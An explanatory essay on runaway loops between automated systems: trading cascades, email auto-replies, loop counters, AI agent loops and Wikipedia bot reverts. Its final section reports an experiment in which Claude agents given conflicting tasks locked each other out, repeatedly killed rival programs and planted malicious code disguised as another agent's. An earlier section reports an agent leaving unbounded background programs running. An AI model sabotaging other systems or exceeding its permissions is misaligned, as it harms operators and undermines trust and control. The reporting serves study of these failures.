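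When two programs react to each other, either can usually end the loop if it stops reacting, but one program that withdraws from a large group may achieve almost nothing. Suppose 100 traders react to every price change and each adds 0.012 to the branching ratio, for a total of 1.2. If one leaves, the ratio falls to 1.188 and the runaway continues. Seventeen would have to leave before the ratio fell below 1. No trader has a single partner to identify or negotiate with, and each one's contribution is tiny. The 2010 seller was an exception because it was so large.

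Trading cascades are worse when the traders are similar. Suppose each of 100 traders has a 10 percent chance of selling after bad news. If they decide independently, about ten will sell, and the chance of 30 or more selling is far below one in a million. If they all run copies of one AI model, and the copies always make the same choice as each other, there is a 10 percent chance that all 100 will sell. The average is ten sellers in both cases, but traders who run the same model may all need buyers at once.

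At this stage the traders are responding to the same news and are not yet in a loop. A loop forms if the falling price leads them to sell again.

In June 2026, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned that if many firms deploy AI agents trained in similar ways on similar data, the agents could "amplify volatility in stress" by reacting to a shock together (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). She distinguished these agents, which pursue goals with little supervision, from the trading algorithms already in use.

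This warning describes a possible future, not a crash that has happened. Anthropic's pricing and job-queue experiments are evidence that copies of a model can behave alike, but those agents weren't trading securities. Sornette's simulations contain no AI traders either, but they suggest that calm periods would be poor evidence of safety, since a market's branching ratio can be low most of the time and still briefly rise above 1.

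Researchers could test Breeden's concern by giving the same simulated shock to a market of identical agents and to one with a mixture of models, then comparing the first wave of selling and the reaction to the price fall. If only the first wave were larger among the identical agents, similarity would be a source of shocks. A larger reaction to the price fall would mean that similarity also strengthens the feedback loop.

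### What a trading halt does and what it costs

CME's pause in 2010 was a market circuit breaker. Like a software circuit breaker, it required no diagnosis. It guarded against a cascade of stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. If stop orders would have moved the E-mini more than six points, the exchange stopped all trades for five seconds. Traders could still place, change and cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set the price at which trading resumed.

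The five-second pause probably worked by giving buyers time to notice the low price and place orders before anyone else could sell. It probably didn't work by slowing the selling program, which measured volume over a full minute and kept selling after the pause. The timing is strong evidence that the pause helped, but one crash isn't enough to tell what would have happened without it.

A halt also stops useful trades. Traders who urgently need to reduce a risk can't do so, and related markets that stay open lose a reference price. Halts respond to the speed of a price change, not its cause, so genuine news can trigger them, and they then delay a price change that may be justified. According to Interactive Brokers, a brokerage firm, CME's current version, Velocity Logic, paused stock index futures several times on April 9, 2025, after the US government announced a pause in tariffs.

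Longer halts can add to the selling they are meant to stop. US rules suspend all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent in a day, and close the market for the day at 20 percent. Traders who see the index nearing such a limit have a reason to sell before trading stops, which economists call the magnet effect. China introduced a similar system in January 2016 with limits of 5 and 7 percent. It closed the stock market early on two of its first four days, and the regulator suspended it, citing the magnet effect.

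## Programs that answer each other's messages

Two vacation auto-replies can form a loop after a single email. Suppose Alice writes to Bob, who is away, and then leaves on vacation too. Bob's program sends a notice that Bob is away, Alice's program replies with its own notice, and Bob's program answers that. Neither person is reading the messages, and if each reply takes a minute, the programs send 1,440 of them a day.

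The loop gain here is 1, since each message leads to one more. Moore (2004), in *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail*, a proposed internet standard, also warns of "sorcerer's apprentice mode", a bug in which one incoming message triggers several outgoing ones, each of which triggers the bug again. This could happen on a mailing list if five members are away and their programs send notices to the whole list. Each notice reaches the other four programs, which each send another, so five notices lead to 20, then 80, then 320.

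### Labels for automatic mail

Moore's main remedy is a label in the message header, the block of technical information that mail programs normally hide. An automatic reply should carry a field named Auto-Submitted with the value "auto-replied", and automatic mail that isn't a reply, such as a nightly report, should carry "auto-generated". An auto-responder should not answer any message in which this field has a value other than "no". Under this rule, Alice's program would have ignored Bob's first notice.

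Moore adds safeguards that work without the label. A vacation program should send the same notice to the same person at most once every seven days. It should reply only if the original message listed its owner as a recipient, which excludes most mailing-list traffic. It can also leave the return address on its notice empty, so that another program has no address to reply to.

The seven-day rule is especially useful because it works without the other program's cooperation. If Alice's program follows it and Bob's follows no rule, Bob's program replies, Alice's replies, Bob's replies again, and the exchange ends after three messages. Alice's program only needs a list of the people it has recently answered, and doesn't have to determine whether Bob's messages come from a program.

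An earlier draft of the Auto-Submitted field from the IETF, which develops internet standards, also included a counter for mail between programs. The counter originally counted down, which left loop control to the sender. One revision made it count up, which left loop control to the recipient. Moore's standard has the label but no counter.

### Counting the servers

Mail can also circle between two servers if each has instructions to forward it to the other. The Auto-Submitted label doesn't help here, because the message may come from a person. But each server normally adds a Received line to the message's header, so a server can count these lines to see how many times servers have already handled it.

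Choosing the limit takes judgment, because a low limit ends a loop sooner but can also reject ordinary mail that has taken a long route. O'Reilly's *Sendmail, 3rd Edition* gives a default of 25 for Sendmail, a widely used mail server program, but recommends 50 or more. Cisco's email gateway stops a message when it finds 100 Received lines.

Routers apply the same idea to packets. Each internet packet starts with a number no higher than 255. Each router subtracts one before passing the packet on, and discards the packet if the number reaches zero.

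A hop limit restricts the length of a chain but not the number of messages in it. With a limit of 25 and one copy per hop, a loop ends after 25 messages. If each message produces two copies at every hop, the 25th hop alone produces more than 33 million. Hop limits therefore work best alongside a rule that each incoming message can trigger at most one reply, which Moore also recommends.

### Web requests that come back

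A high hop count is evidence of a loop, but an identifier can show directly that a message has come back. Content delivery networks use identifiers this way. They keep copies of websites on servers around the world and forward the requests they can't answer themselves. Many websites use more than one such network, and a configuration mistake or an attacker can make two networks forward a request to each other forever.

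*Loop Detection in Content Delivery Networks (CDNs)* (Ludin, Nottingham and Sullivan, 2019) defines a header field called CDN-Loop for detecting request loops. Each network adds its own identifier to the field before forwarding a request. If a network finds its identifier already there when a request arrives, that request has passed through it before. The network can then stop the request on its first return, without choosing a threshold.

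An older field, Via, already recorded a request's route and could in theory have served the same purpose, but it didn't in practice because some servers used it for other things and switched off certain features when it was present. The new field has only one purpose, so networks can more safely add it to every request.

### Amazon Lambda's limit of 16

Lambda is an Amazon service that runs a small program, or function, whenever a certain event occurs. For example, a new message in a queue might start a function that processes it. If the function writes its result back to the same queue by mistake, the result starts the function again. Lambda can run many copies at once, so the owner may soon face a large bill.

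AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops* explains how Lambda detects these loops. Each event carries a hidden count of how many times its chain of events has started the function. When the count reaches about 16, Lambda stops the next run and notifies the owner. The notice can take up to three and a half hours to arrive, so owners depend on the automatic stop to limit the damage. Detection is on by default, and AWS (2026) extended it to all commercial regions in August.

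Some functions restart themselves on purpose. One that downloads a long list page by page might need 40 runs, but Lambda would stop it after about 16. Owners can turn off loop detection for individual functions, though AWS advises them to avoid designing functions that restart themselves.

When Lambda processes several queued messages as a batch, it uses the highest loop count among them and drops the whole batch if that count is above 16, so messages unrelated to the loop can be dropped too. According to AWS, automatic retries after an error don't add to the count, so the counter doesn't protect against retry storms.

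### How marks get lost

The booksellers' programs could only have inferred a loop from prices, which would have left some doubt. A mark that travels with the message removes most of that doubt, because a common cause might make two networks busy at the same moment, but it would not put one network's identifier in a request it receives from the other.

This near certainty depends on every system along the route preserving the mark. Cisco says removing the Received lines is a common cause of runaway mail loops. A company might remove them to hide the layout of its internal network, but its servers would then have no lines to count. For the same reason, Ludin and colleagues require networks to prevent their customers from changing or deleting the CDN-Loop field.

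A mark also fails where systems haven't adopted it. Lambda can follow a chain through four other AWS services, but it can't detect a loop that passes through the DynamoDB database. It also misses functions that use old versions of Amazon's programming tools. For these cases, AWS recommends billing alarms, which are slower but work whatever route the loop takes.

Marks can also be false. Anyone who sends a web request can write a CDN-Loop field, so an attacker could add a network's identifier to make a new request look like a returning one. Networks could sign their entries to prevent this, but the standard doesn't define how. Moore also notes that return addresses are easy to forge.

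Loops are hardest to recognize when a system writes a new message instead of forwarding the old one. When a mail server reports that it could not deliver a message, its report has a new header, so the count of Received lines starts again. Similarly, some internet telephony devices accept a call request on one side and create a new request on the other. *Loop Detection Mechanisms for Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) Back-to-Back User Agents (B2BUAs)* (Kaplan and Pascual, 2014) points out that loops through such devices would eventually end if each device at least copied the remaining hop count into the new request and reduced it by one.

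Agents built from language models write a new message for each reply, and their wording varies, so a loop that keeps returning to the same point may never repeat a sentence. The text of a reply doesn't reliably show how many replies came before it unless the software around the model keeps a count.

### Conversations between language models

*Agents of Chaos* describes a modern version of the mail problem. An agent told to check its email and respond when appropriate kept replying to messages it had already answered. The researchers first asked the agent to devise its own way of tracking its replies, and eventually restricted it to unread messages. This restriction serves much the same purpose as the vacation program's list of people it has answered.

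After the false alarm in which a person had kept two agents talking, the researchers tried to create a real loop. They told two agents, Ash and Flux, to watch each other's posts on the chat service Discord. Each was to answer every post by the other with its thoughts and a follow-up question, so every reply required another.

The published accounts differ on how long the exchange lasted. The February 2026 preprint of *Agents of Chaos* gives at least nine days and about 60,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process), and reports that the owner intervened. The project's website, which links to the raw logs, gives about one hour and reports that the agents then switched off the scheduled jobs that kept the relay going. The shorter figure is probably more reliable because readers can check it against the logs. The difference matters because only the website's account is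 evidence that agents can end such a loop themselves.

By the longer account, the relay used sixty thousand tokens over nine days, or fewer than 300 an hour. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, that would cost 60 cents, which would have been unlikely to trigger a spending alarm.

A check for repetition might have missed the loop too, because Ash and Flux kept producing new work. Without being asked, they designed a protocol for coordinating agents and saved it as a reusable set of instructions.

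The researchers' other attempts had mixed results. Ash handled one well. When the researchers asked it to keep checking its files until nothing had changed, it checked at increasing intervals for about three minutes and then stopped. In the next attempt, each check changed the file that Ash was monitoring. Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. When a researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and conflicts, but it left both programs running.

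In another attempt, Flux mistook its own Discord posts for messages from a second copy of itself. The posts correctly carried Flux's user ID, but Flux took the ID as evidence that the copy existed. Ash worked out what was happening and did not intervene. Flux resolved the confusion after about six minutes. Software that removed an agent's own posts from its incoming messages would have avoided the problem without relying on the model to interpret the ID.

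An agent that recognizes an exchange should end also needs a way to end it. In a separate test, a researcher pressed Ash for one concession after another. Ash said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it answered again whenever somebody addressed it because it had no way to mute a conversation. A vacation program can send nothing, whereas Ash's software started a new turn for each incoming message.

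The researchers provoked most of these cases deliberately, with only a few agents. The cases are good evidence that such failures can happen, but not of how common they are.

### Limits that miss part of the loop

Most frameworks for building AI agents let developers limit the number of steps or turns. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether developers apply these limits where loops can occur. They built a tool, IAL-Scan, that examines an agent's source code without running it.

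The tool first translates the code into a common description of its model calls, tool calls, stopping conditions and limits, because each framework expresses these differently and a loop may exist only in how the framework connects the parts. It then draws the connections as a graph and looks for cycles. It reports a cycle if each pass through it can trigger a costly action or add to the agent's stored text, and if no effective limit covers it. A language model filters out weak candidates, and people review the rest.

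The tool found 340 candidates in 6,549 public projects, and the filter reduced them to 74. Reviewers confirmed 68 of these in 47 projects. The other six candidates were real loops, but each had a limit that the tool failed to detect, such as a default setting of three iterations.

The 47 projects are only 0.7 percent of the total, but the true share is probably higher. Other methods found seven failures that IAL-Scan missed. When Hou and colleagues repeated the analysis twice on the projects with candidates, the two runs covered 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed cases. However, a confirmed case means that the code allows an unlimited loop, not that anyone has seen it run.

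The most common faults were unlimited retries (17 cases), unlimited tool calls (16) and conversations between agents with no limit on turns (14). An assistant that NVIDIA published as a template had a similar fault. If the model returned an empty answer, the code added a request for "a real output" to the conversation and called the model again. The code did not limit the number of attempts, and each one made the conversation longer.

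In 26 of the 68 cases, the loop could end only when the model produced a certain kind of output. Hou and colleagues don't count this as an effective limit, because the model may never produce it. For example, a program that runs until an agent announces that it has finished may never stop.

Even a firm limit can fail to stop a loop if it applies to only part of it. Suppose an executor agent may take ten turns on each task, and an evaluator sends rejected work back as a new task. After 100 rejections, the executor may have taken 1,000 turns without exceeding its limit. Only a limit on the number of rejections, or on the total number of turns across all attempts, would cover the whole loop. Overture's bidding programs had the same problem, because their maximum bids limited each climb but not the number of climbs.

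Hou and colleagues recommend that frameworks set default limits for the whole path and warn developers about any loop the limits don't cover. This would address the structural problem, but a loop can still waste a lot of work before it reaches a limit. Their tool also leaves out cases where agents keep working without making progress and the code alone doesn't show it. Finding those cases requires a record of what the agents did.

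### Looking for repetition in the record

George, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications*, tried to separate wasteful from useful repetition in such records. They built a stock-market assistant with a supervisor and two specialist agents, then gave it 525 questions under each of three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,575 runs. They labeled 57 of these as bad cycles, either because the agent hit its step limit or because it kept regenerating information it already had.

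Their best method works in two stages. It first lists the steps of a run in order and looks for sequences of at least three steps whose frequency is more than half a standard deviation above the average for all sequences in that run. If it finds one, it converts the agents' outputs into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and compares them using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The method confirms the cycle if related outputs score above 0.83.

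The table compares this combined method with three simpler ones. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, recall is the share of bad cycles found, and F1 combines both into a score between 0 and 1.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent links between steps | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Similar outputs | 0.16 | 0.91 | 0.28 |
| Repeated sequences of steps | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
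| Repeated sequences with similar outputs | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.72 |

These scores imply that the combined method found 49 of the 57 bad cycles and raised about 30 false alarms. It classified about 98 percent of all runs correctly, but a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored about 96 percent, because bad cycles were rare.

Checking for similarity alone produced 267 false alarms, many of them from price histories. A method designed for text can rate two companies' share prices over the same dates as very similar, even if the numbers differ substantially. An agent that looked up one company after another therefore appeared repetitive, although it was making progress. Requiring a repeated sequence as well removed most of these errors.

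The method would probably score lower in other uses. George and colleagues chose the thresholds that worked best on these 1,575 runs, all from one application, and don't describe any test on new data. The method also judged complete runs, whereas an agent inside a loop has to decide from the first few repetitions. George and colleagues leave detection during a run to future work.

### A critic and an executor

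The Cloud Security Alliance published one author's design in which a critic agent and a fixer agent pass a solution back and forth. They stop when the critic rates the solution good enough or the fixer reports that it can't fix the problem. Both conditions depend on a model's judgment, so neither sets a firm limit on how long the exchange can run.

Suppose a critic and an executor use this design to prepare a project summary. The owner wants the summary to fit on one page and justify every cost. The first draft, version A, fits on one page but has no cost table. Version B has the table but runs to two pages.

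| Round | Critic's objection | Executor's change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The costs lack support | Adds a cost table | Version B |
| 2 | The summary is too long | Removes the table | Version A |
| 3 | Readers can't see where the money goes | Adds the table | Version B |
| 4 | Busy managers won't turn the page | Removes the table | Version A |

Each objection is reasonable and each change answers it, but the pair is in a livelock. The next table shows when four possible checks would first trigger and an example of useful work each could interrupt. The limits are illustrative.

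| Check | Triggers in | Useful work it could interrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of ten rounds | Round 10 | Fixing a draft with twelve separate faults |
| Budget of 200,000 tokens | Round 20 | Reading several long documents |
| Objection similar in meaning to an earlier one | Round 3 | Repairing a hundred broken links one at a time |
| Return to an earlier version | Round 2 | Undoing a change that didn't work |

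A limit on the number of rounds is the simplest safeguard and doesn't require any understanding of the conversation. It fails if a manager program restarts the two programs after each unsuccessful attempt, because each restart resets the count.

The budget figure is based on each round adding 1,000 tokens and the models rereading the whole conversation once per round. They process 1,000 tokens in the first round, 2,000 in the second and a total of 210,000 by the end of the 20th. Doubling the number of rounds therefore roughly quadruples the total. A shared budget covers restarts and extra agents if they all draw on it, but it would be slow to stop an exchange that uses few tokens, like the one between Ash and Flux.

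Comparing messages word for word would find nothing here, since the critic never repeats a sentence. Comparing their meanings might match the third objection to the first, but only if the comparison includes messages before the previous one, because consecutive objections demand opposite things. The result also depends on the threshold, as in the stock-market experiment.

The check on shared state detects the loop earliest because it uses the summary itself rather than the conversation about it. The software can store a short fingerprint of each version and compare every new version with all earlier ones, since comparing it only with the previous version would show a change every time. A single return to version A could be a sensible correction, so it would be reasonable to wait until round 4, when the same pair of changes has occurred twice.

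But fingerprints match only if the versions are identical. If the executor words the cost table slightly differently each time, version B never recurs exactly, and a small edit elsewhere would keep version A from matching too. A better measure is how many of the owner's requirements the draft meets, which here is one of two in every round, regardless of wording. The same measure could have exposed the relay between Ash and Flux, which kept creating new material that met none of their owner's requirements. However, somebody has to state the requirements in a form that software can check, which is easier when the goal is to pass tests than when it is to write well.

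It would be sensible to use the progress measure as an early alarm and keep a limit on the whole exchange in case the measure fails. Stopping the agents would still leave the summary unfinished. The page limit and the cost table conflict, so the executor would have to ask the owner which matters more.

### Passing a count between agents

The critic and the executor might belong to different companies. Each company could limit its own agent's turns within a run, but messages to the other agent wouldn't carry that limit. If every incoming message starts a new run, both agents can stay within their limits while the exchange continues. A hop count shared by both sides would track the whole exchange.

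Such a count should not depend on the model's text, because a model might leave it out or change it while rewriting the message. Moore similarly allows an email's subject line to begin with "Auto:" to inform people, but says software should not treat that word as proof that the message is automatic. The software around an AI agent would need to copy the count from each incoming message into the reply and add one. Both companies would have to support the same field, and either could reset it.

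A company that can't rely on the other system can still count its own replies to each correspondent, as Alice's vacation program did. A vacation program can stop after one reply, but agents working together need a higher limit because a long exchange between them may be useful. The count also works only if the company can recognize the correspondent, so it wouldn't catch an agent that used a new account for each message.

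## Wikipedia bots that undo each other's edits

Wikipedia bots that undo each other's edits are usually not in a harmful loop. Volunteers run the bots to do routine jobs, such as repairing links and removing vandalism, and the site keeps a public record of every edit. In 2017, two research teams studied cases where one bot reversed another's edit. The first reported conflicts that sometimes lasted for years, but the second found that almost all of the reversals were ordinary maintenance.

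### Counting the reversals

Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017), in *Even good bots fight*, analyzed 13 language editions of Wikipedia from its launch in January 2001 to 2010 or 2011, depending on the edition. They identified 1,549 bots. To find reverts, which are edits that restore an earlier version of an article, they compared fingerprints of the full text after each edit. If an article went from version A to version B and back to A, whoever restored A had reverted whoever wrote B.

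On English Wikipedia, bots reverted other bots an average of 105 times each over the period, while people reverted other people an average of 3 times. The average for bots was 185 on Portuguese Wikipedia and 24 on German Wikipedia. But bots make far more edits than people, and reverts were a smaller share of bots' edits than of people's. Tsvetkova and colleagues acknowledged that the higher count did not mean bots fought more. The difference between the Portuguese and German editions also disappeared once they accounted for the number of edits.

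The claim of long conflicts came from following pairs of bots over time. Suppose bot i reverts bot j a total of rᵢ times, and j reverts i a total of rⱼ times. Two of the study's measures were

imbalance = |rᵢ − rⱼ| / (rᵢ + rⱼ)

reciprocity = number of changes of direction / (rᵢ + rⱼ − 1)

The direction changes when the next revert comes from the other bot. If two bots take turns for ten reverts, imbalance is 0 and reciprocity is 1. Pairs of bots were more balanced and reciprocal than pairs of people. They were also slower. Typically a month passed between their reverts, compared with two minutes, a day or a year for people.

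Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that bots had "sterile 'fights'" that could continue for years, probably because their owners could not formally coordinate. They found that most of the reverts came from bots maintaining links between language editions, and believed this conflict had ended after 2013, when the shared database Wikidata took over those links. Popular Science's *Wikipedia bots spent years fighting silent, tiny battles with each other* described the bots as "waging war for years on end".

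### Asking what each edit was for

Geiger and Halfaker (2017) repeated the analysis on newer data in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*. They found 924,945 bot-to-bot reverts in seven language editions from 2001 to 2016, including 561,936 in articles. They too defined a revert as an edit that restored an exact earlier version, but they also investigated why the bots made these edits.

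Half of the reverts in articles came more than 62 days after the original edit, which already suggested that few were conflicts. In 93.9 percent of cases, the reverted bot never reverted the other bot on the same article.

This is compatible with the first study's finding that bots often reverted each other in turn, because that study followed each pair of bots across all articles, while Geiger and Halfaker counted each article separately. Suppose bot A reverts bot B on 50 articles, and B reverts A on 50 others. Across all articles, the pair has 100 reverts, split evenly, even though neither bot ever reverted the other back on the same article.

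To learn what the edits were for, Geiger and Halfaker first studied selected cases by reading the edits, the bots' approved tasks and related discussions. They then classified the rest using edit summaries, the short explanations that accompany edits. They wrote more than 60 text patterns, each matching summaries for one kind of job, and checked random samples of the matches by hand, adding and correcting patterns until few reverts remained unclassified. The table gives the results for articles on English Wikipedia.

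| Type of bot-to-bot revert | Share |
|---|---|
| Maintaining links between language editions | 49.4% |
| Fixing redirects after somebody renamed an article | 45.2% |
| Removing outdated page-protection notices | 1.2% |
| Other routine work | 1.5% |
| Identified conflict | 1.4% |
| Possible conflict (summary contains "revert") | 0.4% |
| Unclassified | 1.1% |

Across all seven editions, the two kinds of link maintenance made up 95.8 percent of bot-to-bot reverts in articles. Geiger and Halfaker estimated that at most 4 percent were real conflicts, counting every unclassified case as a conflict. Their narrower estimate was about 0.5 percent, or 3,007 reverts. It included only identified or possible conflicts and unclassified cases in which the same two bots had reverted each other more than once on a page, within 180 days of the original edit.

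Those two conditions alone would have been a poor test. They matched 30,642 reverts, and about 90 percent of these were routine work, so a detector that looked only for quick, repeated reversals would have raised at least nine false alarms for every real conflict.

The result depends on Geiger and Halfaker's judgment of what counts as routine. Both were longtime Wikipedia contributors who had helped develop bots, and Halfaker worked for the foundation that runs the site. Their experience helped them interpret the edits, but it also gave them a stake in the result. They published their code and samples so others could check the classification. Their method could also miss conflicts in which a bot undid only part of an edit.

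### Two histories that look alike

One routine case began with an article on relations between Japan and the United States. In July 2008, an editor replaced the hyphen in its title with a longer dash, and the old title became a redirect, a page that sends readers to the article. In February 2009, another editor added spaces around the dash, so the original redirect led to a second redirect instead of the article. Within five hours, a bot named Xqbot had pointed the original redirect directly to the new title.

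Seven months later, a third editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot pointed the redirect back to the title without them. This restored the redirect's exact text from before Xqbot's edit, so it counted as a revert. Yet both bots used the same code to do the same job, and each made its edit after a person renamed the article.

The other case was a real conflict. Mathbot updated lists of mathematicians and mathematical topics every day. It wrote the name in each link twice, once for the destination and once for the text that readers see. FrescoBot, which ran every month or two, removed the unnecessary second name, and Mathbot's next update put it back. The exchange lasted from April 2010 to October 2012 and included 41 back-and-forth reverts. Neither developer objected to the other's goal, and a developer fixed the problem after somebody raised it on a discussion page.

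| | Redirect | List of mathematicians |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | Title without spaces | Name written twice |
| Version B | Xqbot changes it to the title with spaces | FrescoBot removes the second name |
| Version A again | DarknessBot removes the spaces | Mathbot restores the second name |
| What happened between B and A | An editor renamed the article | Nothing outside the two bots |
| What would cause the next reversal | Another change of title | FrescoBot's next scheduled run |

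A record of page versions contains only the information in the first three rows. The last two rows show why one exchange stopped when people stopped renaming the article, while the other could have continued indefinitely.

The long gap between the redirect edits is a clue, but timing is not always as helpful. When an administrator temporarily locks a page, one bot may add a notice and another may remove it when the lock expires, often after 7 or 30 days. If administrators lock the page repeatedly, the two bots keep reversing each other. Ten such alternating reverts would have the same imbalance and reciprocity as ten between Mathbot and FrescoBot.

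In each of these cases, one bot's action affected what the other did next. If Xqbot had left the redirect alone, the redirect would already have led to the right title after the third renaming, and DarknessBot would have had nothing to fix. One revert shows only that the second bot's action depended on the first's. Repeated reverts in both directions are good evidence that the bots are coupled, but not that the coupling is harmful.

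### How the interpretation changed

Two of the first study's four authors later accepted much of this criticism. *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024) cites the replication and says that back-and-forth reverts between bots "rarely indicate direct opinion conflict". It describes these reverts as routine maintenance or a reflection of conflicts between the bots' owners. But *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) again cites the 2017 study as an example of "persistent conflicts" between software agents.

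A smaller study, Newcomb and Mangane's *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?*, supports the replication. It examined samples of edits that four bots made on English Wikipedia in January 2019 and found no conflicts between bots. Two of the bots mostly reverted themselves, because updating a list or table often meant deleting old entries and adding them again. In 93 percent of cases where people reverted AnomieBOT's edits to articles, they undid a person's edit at the same time. AnomieBOT had often just tidied up a contribution that another editor then rejected.

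But reverts did help expose a malfunction. On January 7, RonBot began marking footballers' articles as having no playing position, although most of them already listed one. Users, other bots or RonBot itself reverted 87 percent of the edits it made that day. Users reported the problem, and RonBot's operator seemed to be repairing it two or three days later. The study counted only reversals within 24 hours as reverts, so it excluded many of RonBot's own corrections.

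Newcomb and Mangane also found a short loop between a bot and people. Editors tried to change a page that Cyberbot I maintained, and the bot restored its version each time. The exchange ended when somebody moved the page to get around the bot.

### How Wikipedia limits bot conflicts

After the first 2017 study, Yasseri told reporters that conflicts arose mainly because bots lacked central supervision. Halfaker, Konieczny and Bayer (2017), in *Wikipedia bots fight*, pointed out that English Wikipedia already had a Bot Approvals Group and many other editions had similar groups. A bot may edit articles only after this group has approved a specific task, and other editors can object before it gives approval.

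In February 2013, Adam Shoreland applied to have Addbot remove links that Wikidata had made redundant. The request was discussed and approved within two days. In March, Addbot reverted 146,614 edits by other bots in about 20 days. It was carrying out a plan that the community had already agreed on, so a simple count of reverts would wrongly suggest an enormous conflict.

Approval can't prevent every conflict, because two acceptable tasks may clash, as Mathbot's and FrescoBot's did. People can also give bots contradictory instructions. In August 2009, editors decided to rename a category of video games. An administrator told Cydebot to move the articles to the new category but forgot to remove an old redirect, which RussBot followed by moving the articles back. Cydebot then moved them again. RussBot's developer noticed, removed the redirect and contacted Cydebot's developer.

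They could resolve this quickly because Wikipedia links each bot to a responsible person. Bots normally have their own accounts, and their operators must respond to concerns or risk losing approval. The bot policy also requires operators to disclose when another user directs a bot's edit, usually by linking to that user in the edit summary.

Editors can also place a template called "nobots" on a page to keep bots away. If FrescoBot had obeyed this template, editors could have used it to protect Mathbot's lists without changing either program. But bots don't have to obey it, according to Wiktenauer, a historical fencing wiki that uses the same template. A badly written list of excluded bots may also block only one of them, or none.

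Administrators can temporarily block a bot that malfunctions or goes beyond its approved task. English Wikipedia had about 1,250 administrators in 2017, so an editor who spotted a problem had many people to ask. Like a circuit breaker, a block can stop the bot before anyone has diagnosed the problem, but it may also interrupt useful work by the same account.

Speed limits are less effective against this kind of loop because it can run far below them. Tsvetkova and colleagues report that bots usually had to wait ten seconds between edits, or five when fighting vandalism. A ten-second wait still allows 8,640 edits a day. The fastest bot conflict that Geiger and Halfaker found, in July 2016, produced 41 reverts on one article in four days, or about ten a day.

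### Checking the stated purpose

The two bots in that conflict were AnomieBOT and CyberBot II. CyberBot II was supposed to add archived copies of web pages to references with dead links, but a bug made it delete part of the reference instead. AnomieBOT repaired the damage, and CyberBot II deleted the text again. The pair made 396 reverts across 15 pages before CyberBot II's developer switched it off and fixed the bug.

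CyberBot II's edit summaries still described these deletions as "Rescuing 1 sources" because its developer had written the summary in advance. An edit summary therefore describes what an edit is meant to do, which may differ from what it does. CyberBot II could have caught the error by checking whether each reference contained an archive link after its edit. Similarly, DarknessBot could confirm that a redirect led directly to the article.

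Mathbot would have needed a different check, since its edits did what its developer intended. Before each update, it could have compared the page with its last version and looked up who had shortened the links. It would have repeatedly found FrescoBot making the same correction. Mathbot could then have stopped restoring the second name and asked its developer which form to use. Leaving the links short would have ended the loop with almost no effect on readers, since the short links led to the same articles.

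Sometimes the bots' purposes conflict. Mathbot also linked to redirects and to disambiguation pages, which list several articles with similar names, because mathematics editors used its lists as an index. Other bots replaced these links to follow Wikipedia's guidelines, and Mathbot restored them. The developers understood each other's reasons but disagreed about which should take priority. After two months and 17,500 words of discussion, editors agreed that Mathbot would follow the guidelines in the public lists and maintain a separate index for the mathematics editors.

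## AI agents given incompatible jobs on one server

Agents built from language models could in principle settle a conflict like Mathbot's themselves, because they can read each other's work, guess the reasons behind it and write an explanation. Anthropic tested whether they would in the same August 2026 study that included the pricing game and the job queue, and found that some did, but only after fighting each other.

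### Three migrations of one program

In each episode, three copies of the same Claude model worked on separate virtual machines, and a fourth machine ran a Python program. Anthropic told one copy to migrate the program to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript, without telling any of them about the others. It watched each episode for four hours and ran 120 episodes per model.

At most one agent could succeed, because only one version could replace the original. The agents also had administrator rights on the shared machine, so each could change or remove almost anything there, including the other agents' access.

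Even polite agents could have ended up in livelock. Suppose each checks the shared machine every five minutes and reinstalls its own version whenever it finds another. If the three agents check at different times, the program changes language 36 times an hour, or 144 times in a four-hour episode. Each agent keeps completing its task, but no version lasts more than a few minutes.

The real agents all quickly assumed that somebody was deliberately obstructing their work, and they began to protect it and sabotage the others' work. Their attacks grew more aggressive over time. They locked one another out, used automated programs to repeatedly shut down rival programs, and planted malicious code that seemed to come from another agent.

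Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups. An episode ended by force if one agent shut the others out, and by passivity if all but one gave up. It ended in a truce if all three agreed on a resolution, such as standing down. The remaining episodes were still unsettled after four hours.

Passivity could end the conflict only if two of the three agents withdrew, since the other two could keep fighting if only one did. It also favored the agent that showed the least restraint, because its version survived.

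### How the episodes ended

The older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, did worst.

| Model | How episodes ended | Time to resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Mostly by force or not at all | Dozens of episodes unsettled after four hours |
| Opus 4.8 | Some truces, with apologies | Mostly within two hours |
| Mythos Preview | Some truces, including some that followed a lockout | Mostly within two hours |
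| Mythos 5 | Truces in 98 percent, including some that followed a lockout | Mostly within two hours |

For Mythos 5, 98 percent is about 118 of the 120 episodes. If Anthropic ran the same setup many more times, the share of truces would probably fall between 94 and just over 99 percent.

However, the figure describes only how episodes ended. In some Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 episodes, one agent first won by locking out the other two, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. Those episodes count as truces, but the agent had already shown that it could remove the others, which may have affected the terms.

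Anthropic therefore doesn't assume that a model gets better at making peace as its other abilities improve. A model that is better at carrying out plans can also use force sooner.

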